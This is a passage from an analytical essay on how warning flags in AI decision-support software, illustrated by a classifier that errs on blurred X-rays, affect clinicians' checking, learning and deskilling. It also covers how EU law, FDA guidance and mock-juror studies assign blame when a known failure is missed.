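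When flags are weak, an even smaller drop in the share of errors caught elsewhere cancels their benefit. If users tired of flags and caught only 30% of the errors inside the region, the break-even rate would be 13% at 40% coverage and 19% at 10% coverage. Alert fatigue and reliance on silence could then both do damage, because users would ignore flags and still feel reassured when none appeared. Dixon and colleagues' results suggest that the two problems don't always occur together, since false alarms made their students less willing to rely on silence.

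The calculation covers only the AI's wrong answers. A user who checks unflagged cases will also overturn some of the 870 right answers outside the region. If she catches 20% of the 30 errors there, she corrects six. If she also overturns more than six right answers, or 0.7% of the 870, her checking lowers overall accuracy, and flags that led her to check less would help.

Whether it is harmful for users to check fewer unflagged cases depends on who is checking and what happens when they disagree with the AI. The people judging hotel reviews would have done better to accept the AI's answer in nearly all unflagged cases. An experienced clinician changes fewer correct answers to wrong ones and can ask for another image before overruling the classifier. A missed disease may also be much worse than an unnecessary second scan. It would therefore be a real loss if clinicians checked fewer unflagged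 cases, but Cabrera and colleagues tested no experts.

### Whether users learn the regions

A user could keep checking unflagged cases and still never learn what the flagged cases have in common. Research on motor skills gives some reason to expect this. *Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning* (Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter, 1984) reviews experiments in which people practised a movement and were told how far off their attempts had been. Frequent feedback improved their performance during practice, but in some experiments, people who had received feedback less often did better once it stopped. The reviewers suggested that frequent feedback can guide people so effectively that they come to depend on it, and argued that researchers should measure learning after removing the feedback.

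A flag also supplies something the user would otherwise have to work out, but the comparison with feedback on a movement is loose. That feedback comes after the attempt and concerns the learner's own mistake, while a flag comes before the decision and indicates only that the AI is more likely to be wrong. Recognizing a kind of image is also a very different task from moving a lever the right distance.

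Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied doctors whose situation is closer to the clinician's. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen during an examination. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with those that doctors still did without the software afterwards. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

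This works as a withdrawal test, and the result is worrying because the doctors were experienced. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never used the software, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It also covered only a few months and can't show whether the doctors would have recovered their earlier performance. The software differs from a flag because it finds the polyp, so a doctor who relies on it can stop searching, whereas a flag prompts the clinician to look harder. With flags, a decline in searching would be more likely on the unflagged images, so the study bears more on the first claim than on the second.

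By contrast, Cabrera and colleagues saw people improve over time when they worked with flags on hotel reviews and birds. The researchers conclude that flags help people learn faster how to work with an AI, but the flags were on the screen throughout. People may have learned which reviews the AI gets wrong, or only what to do when a message appears. Both would produce the same improvement, but only the first kind of learning would still help after the flags were removed.

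In their written comments, participants in both groups that used the AI noted that it failed on the flagged kinds of cases, and somewhat more of those who had seen flags mentioned this. In the bird task, however, people without flags described more general patterns that were also correct. One wrote that the AI recognized the main class of bird but "might get the sub class incorrect", which was true of both the wrens and the woodpeckers. Someone who had worked that out could be careful with sparrows too, while someone who had only read the flags might watch for just the four named species. This is only a hypothesis, because it rests on a few comments that the researchers themselves call inconsistent.

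How much users learn from a flag probably depends on its wording. Cabrera and colleagues' messages about images named the two classes involved, so anyone who read them learned which cases the warning covered. The message about reviews referred only to "this type of instance", so people had to work out the type. A flag that reads "blurred image" is as easy to show as one that reads "lower accuracy", and a clinician is more likely to remember it when she works without the software.

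### Taking the flags away

None of the experiments on AI flags described so far was designed to remove the flags and test the same people again. Mozannar and colleagues came close unintentionally, because about half of the people who took their full lessons worked without recommendations after getting used to them. Comparing these people with the other half would show whether the recommendations had left them better or worse at judging the detector on their own, but the published averages combine both orders.

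Boelhouwer and colleagues' digital tutor for drivers offers a clearer test of something similar, because people later drove without its reminders. They still told safe situations from unsafe ones at least as well as drivers who had read a brochure, so one session didn't seem to make them dependent on the tutor. But the tutor also gave them lessons and feedback, which flags don't. The chatbot that helped people judge news stories is a counterexample, since their unaided accuracy fell over four weeks. However, flags are more like the tutor because they leave the decision to the user.

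A proper withdrawal test would give one group the AI alone and another the AI with flags, and then have both work without flags. It should include cases from the region, to show whether people had learned the region, and errors outside it, to show whether they had stopped looking for them. The second effect is harder to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 20% to 10%, researchers would need about 200 unflagged errors per group, treating each error as independent. They would need roughly 3,000 per group to detect a fall to 17%, which is enough to cancel the gain from flags at 10% coverage. If the AI is wrong on one unflagged case in thirty, 3,000 errors would require 90,000 unflagged cases.

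Researchers could save time by planting extra errors, but people who meet an error every few minutes will check more than people who meet one a day. The students in the gauge experiment, who kept checking, met errors that frequently. A developer with many users could instead turn flags on for a random subset of them and compare how often each group accepts unflagged answers that later prove wrong. This would test the first claim in real work, as long as the correct answers eventually become known.

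### Fading flags out

If people come to depend on flags, a developer could remove them gradually. The developer might flag every blurred image in the first weeks, then three-quarters of them, then half, so that users have to recognize more of them on their own. This approach draws on research on practice, in which people often learned more when feedback became less frequent.

With real patients, fading the flags immediately leaves more errors uncorrected. In the example above, a user with flags on the whole region catches 9 of the 20 errors there. If the software flags a random half of the region and she hasn't learned to recognize the rest, she catches 4.5 of the flagged errors and 2 of the others. That leaves 2.5 more errors uncorrected per 1,000 cases, all on images the developer knew to be risky. To avoid this increase, she would have to catch 45% of the errors on unflagged blurred images,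 and by then she would hardly need the flags.

The developer can avoid this drawback by fading flags only in practice sessions that use old images with known diagnoses. A user who recognizes the blurred images in practice has shown that she learned the region, and flags can stay on for live cases. The developer could also show the flag after the user gives her own answer but before she signs the report. She would then judge the image and the classifier without help, learn immediately whether the image belonged to a known region, and still be able to change her answer. This approach deserves a trial because it gives her practice and still warns her before she signs, although it would slow her down and people may be reluctant to revise an answer they have already given.

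Fading helps less with errors outside the regions. It may help a little, because a user who knows that some risky images carry no flag has less reason to trust the AI on an unflagged image. But fading would teach her to look for blur, and these errors have causes that nobody has identified.

### If the flags stay

Losing skill may not matter as long as the flags remain. People who use calculators lose some speed at mental arithmetic, and few suffer for it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that losing a narrow skill is less of a concern when the tool is highly reliable, the skill is well defined and errors do little harm. The paper argues that language models fail these conditions because they are unreliable across many tasks and may weaken people's judgement in general.

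Recognizing blurred X-rays is a narrow skill, and software can do it well. If the software flags 90% of the cases in the region, about two of the 20 errors there will go unflagged. A clinician who could recognize blur herself might catch 45% of those two, and one who couldn't might catch 20%, a difference of about half an error per 1,000 cases. If a clinician's catch rate outside the region fell from 20% to 10%, she would miss three more errors per 1,000 cases for as long as she used the flags. So the reply works fairly well for knowledge of the regions, but it doesn't address the concern about unflagged cases.

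It also assumes that the flags stay. A clinician may move to a hospital that uses the same classifier without them, or the software that measures blur may fail. In the example, she would then catch at most four of the 20 errors in the region, down from nine, and fewer if she had lost some of her earlier skill. If the interface keeps showing the classifier's answers after the blur check has failed, she will be relying on the absence of a flag when it no longer means anything. The developer can reduce this risk, and the interface should tell her when the check is off.

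A model update can make the old regions irrelevant, in which case a user who never memorized them has less to unlearn. She needs the habit of asking whether an answer makes sense, which applies to every version of the model. According to the paper on overreliance, better models make this harder because their remaining errors look more convincing. A developer who intends to keep flags on permanently can therefore spend less effort on making users memorize the regions and more on finding out whether they still look closely at unflagged images.

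## Who is answerable when a known failure is missed

A hospital can have software recognize blurred images, but a clinician still signs the report. Being answerable for a case means having to justify the decision afterwards to a patient, an employer or a court, and facing the consequences if the justification isn't good enough. With flags, the software recognizes these images instead of the clinician, but she is still answerable for the case unless a law, a contract or a court ruling changes that.

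### Three ways to miss the same tumour

Suppose the classifier reports no disease on a blurred X-ray, the clinician agrees, and the patient turns out to have a tumour. The developer knew that the classifier often misses disease on blurred images.

Suppose a hospital taught a staff member about the AI's errors on blurred images in March, and she had forgotten by September. She had to recognize such a case herself and didn't. Her forgetting was predictable, even though it seems natural to blame her. A hospital that teaches once and never checks what its staff remember can expect them to miss many of these cases, even if it can't know who will miss which one.

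The user may instead have dismissed a flag. In the worked example, someone who dismissed every flag would be right about six times in seven, but a court hears only about the wrong dismissals. She then seems to have little excuse, because the software recognized the case correctly. The court may also see a log of when the flag appeared and when she closed it, whereas a forgotten lesson leaves little evidence beyond an attendance list.

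In the third version, the image was blurred, but the software measured it as just sharp enough, so no flag appeared. The software was supposed to flag such images, but the clinician signed the report. If the hospital had told her to rely on the flags for blur, she did as instructed. If it had also taught her to recognize blur, a lawyer could argue that she should have noticed it. Combining teaching with flags could therefore expose her to more blame than flags alone.

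### The EU AI Act

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) sets out duties for AI developers and users. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. These duties fall mostly on *providers*, who develop a system or have it developed and sell it under their own name, and on *deployers*, such as hospitals, who use it.

Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must state its expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. They must also describe circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider who knows that blur causes errors would have to include this, and a document is enough for that part of the duty. But Article 13 also requires the system to be designed so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately.

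Article 14 emphasizes the interface more. Providers must design the system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Providers can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

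A manual alone would probably not satisfy Article 14, but the article doesn't explicitly require a warning for each risky case. A provider could argue that a blur reading on the screen, an override button and training by the hospital are enough. The text also leaves room for a patient's lawyer to reply that oversight isn't effective if the software can detect blur but doesn't warn the clinician.

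Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product laws protect people well enough to limit these duties. The two articles may therefore never apply to a hospital's classifier in their present form.

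Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, but the amendment weakened it. Providers and deployers once had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but now they have to take measures to "support the development" of it and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Training is enough to meet this duty, and nobody has to check what people remember months later. The duty covers only an organization's own staff and others who use AI on its behalf, so the hospital, rather than the developer, is responsible for training the clinician. Article 26, which will apply from the same dates as Articles 13 and 14, also requires deployers to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

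Under the amendment, if another company turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes" where relevant. But this information goes to the new provider, and the original provider doesn't have to share it if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

### Liability for a defective product

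The AI Act sets out what companies must do in advance. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets injured people claim compensation from manufacturers afterwards, without proving negligence. It treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older rules still cover earlier products.

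A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its instructions and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. Warnings therefore count, but according to a recital to the directive, they can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. The same recital mentions lapses of concentration as a kind of misuse that manufacturers may have to foresee.

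No manual, training course or flag would guarantee the developer a defence. A court could ask whether people are entitled to expect a classifier to warn about blur when blur is easy to measure, and whether the classifier should have given an answer on a blurred image at all. The directive doesn't prescribe an interface, but if the developer left out a feasible and effective warning, that would be relevant to both questions.

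The directive also limits how far a dismissed flag can protect the developer. If a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced. When a patient sues, the clinician is a third party. A court may consider the clinician's dismissal of the flag when deciding whether the classifier was defective and whether it caused the injury. If the court finds both, the clinician's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. National law may still let the developer recover some of the money from the hospital, and the patient may be able to sue the hospital for negligence.

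### The American guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including much medical software. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a device. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and is not binding.

Software that analyses medical images is still a device, so the X-ray classifier doesn't qualify for the exemption. The guidance doesn't settle which rules apply to the classifier. It is more relevant to a program that recommends antibiotics from a patient's symptoms and records. To qualify, such a program must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

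The FDA recommends that either the software or its labelling provide general information, including results that let the professional judge the program's limits, such as patient groups in which its performance is untested or highly variable. It recommends that the output itself include information about the individual patient and "other knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

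Under the FDA's guidance, if a patient's previous antibiotics are missing from the record, the output should show this. If the record is complete but the program does badly on patients over 85, a warning in the labelling could be enough. A developer could read "knowns" to include the fact that a patient belongs to a group for which the program does badly, but the guidance's examples concern problems with the data. The FDA also advises against overloading users with information and recommends putting what is most relevant to the decision first, which favours a few warnings over a long list.

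A warning isn't enough if the user has no time to act on it. The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions ineligible for the exemption because professionals are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The exemption doesn't decide who is liable, but the same reasoning applies to flags, since a clinician with ten seconds to decide isn't really checking the AI's answer even if a flag appears.

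### How mock jurors assign blame

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized study of the impact of AI on perceived legal liability for radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions of the case an AI had found the abnormality, and in others it had missed it too. Some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

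The table shows the share who sided against the radiologist in the brain bleed case. The bottom right figure comes from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The other figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a web page by AZmed, which sells radiology software.

| | No error rate given | Error rate given |
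|---|---|---|
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% | 48.8% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | about 33% |

When the AI had found the bleed, participants heard its *false discovery rate*, which was 50%, meaning half of the abnormalities it reported weren't there. When the AI had missed the bleed, they heard its *false omission rate*, the share of its "no abnormality" answers that were wrong. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 133 people, and the 24-point drop in the top row could plausibly be from 13 to 35 points. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer, and 63.5% did when the AI had missed it.

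A flag warns that the AI may be wrong, while the AI's findings in this study warn that the patient may be ill. But both can leave a record of a warning that the clinician didn't follow. Jurors might therefore judge a clinician more harshly for dismissing a flag than for making the same mistake as the AI with no warning on the screen, whether she forgot a lesson or no flag appeared. Nobody seems to have tested this.

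If the effect of error rates carries over, jurors should hear how often the flags are right, because it is easier to understand why a clinician dismissed one when most are false alarms. The patient's lawyer would choose a different figure, such as the 27% of "no disease" answers on blurred images that the classifier got wrong in the worked example. Only 5% of its answers overall were wrong, so it would also be true to tell jurors that the classifier is rarely wrong.

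How a radiologist uses the AI also seems to affect blame. In a follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the AI had found a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. Participants judged the radiologist less harshly if he had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, rather than only after. A flag that withholds the AI's answer until the clinician has given her own creates a similar record of independent judgement. But AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that nobody knows whether a second reading lowers blame when the AI also misses the abnormality, as it did with the blurred X-ray.

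These studies measure reactions to short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence, and many claims never reach a jury. AZmed's title claims that transparency reduces lawsuits, but the study didn't measure lawsuits.

### A duty to warn at the case

If the developer knows that an image is risky and could easily warn the clinician, it arguably has a duty to flag the image. Without a flag, she has to rely on her memory for information the software already has.

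In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi made an economic version of the argument, proposing that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A developer has to write a blur check only once, whereas refreshers would take 500 clinicians roughly 670 hours a year in total, on the invented figures used earlier. Flags also take up users' time, so the comparison is incomplete, but software can clearly detect blur at a lower cost than clinicians can.

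This duty doesn't extend to errors outside known regions, and it is weaker where the software can't reliably detect that a case falls in one. It also doesn't require a flag wherever the AI is slightly less accurate than usual, so a developer could fulfil it with a few well-chosen flags.

### Warnings that protect the developer

Critics of such warnings worry about who will be blamed if a user still misses the error. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

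One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because of a control-room light, which showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Official accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although the design of the control room had misled them. A clinician who takes the absence of a flag to mean that an image is safe could make a similar mistake.

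Elish's argument rests on case histories, but an experiment supports part of it. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. When only the human or only the machine had made a mistake, people blamed that one more. When both had, they blamed the machine less. When a user dismisses a flag on a wrong answer, the user and the classifier have both made a mistake, so people may blame the classifier less there too.

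Dismissible flags may also weaken the developer's incentive to improve the product. They are cheap to add, and they let the product keep showing its answer on images where it often fails. Each dismissal adds to the evidence against the clinician. If she takes the blame, the developer has less reason to fix the classifier or to withhold its answer on blurred images, since withholding answers would show customers its weakness. Under the European directive, the developer can't use her mistake to reduce what it owes the patient, but she may still lose her job or her reputation.

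This is a stronger objection to how people assign blame than to flags themselves. If flags help clinicians catch more tumours, removing them to protect clinicians from blame would harm patients. Hospitals and developers could instead divide responsibility differently. A hospital could record how often flags are right and disclose those records whenever it investigates a dismissed flag. Its contract could make the developer answerable for blurred images that the software fails to flag. None of this would bind a jury, but it would make the clinician less likely to take all the blame.

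Both sides can agree on much of the third version of the missed tumour. The developer failed in any duty it had to flag the image. The clinician had no control over the blur check, so if blame should follow control, she is not to blame for its failure. Both sides can also agree that a hospital shares the blame for a lesson it never refreshed. They disagree mainly about the dismissed flag. The most important question is whether the flag gave her a realistic chance to do better. If flags are usually right and she could have ordered another image, it is fair to expect her to explain why she didn't. If most flags are false alarms and she had no time, no second image and no colleague to ask, she could do little about the danger, and it would be unfair to blame her for dismissing the flag.
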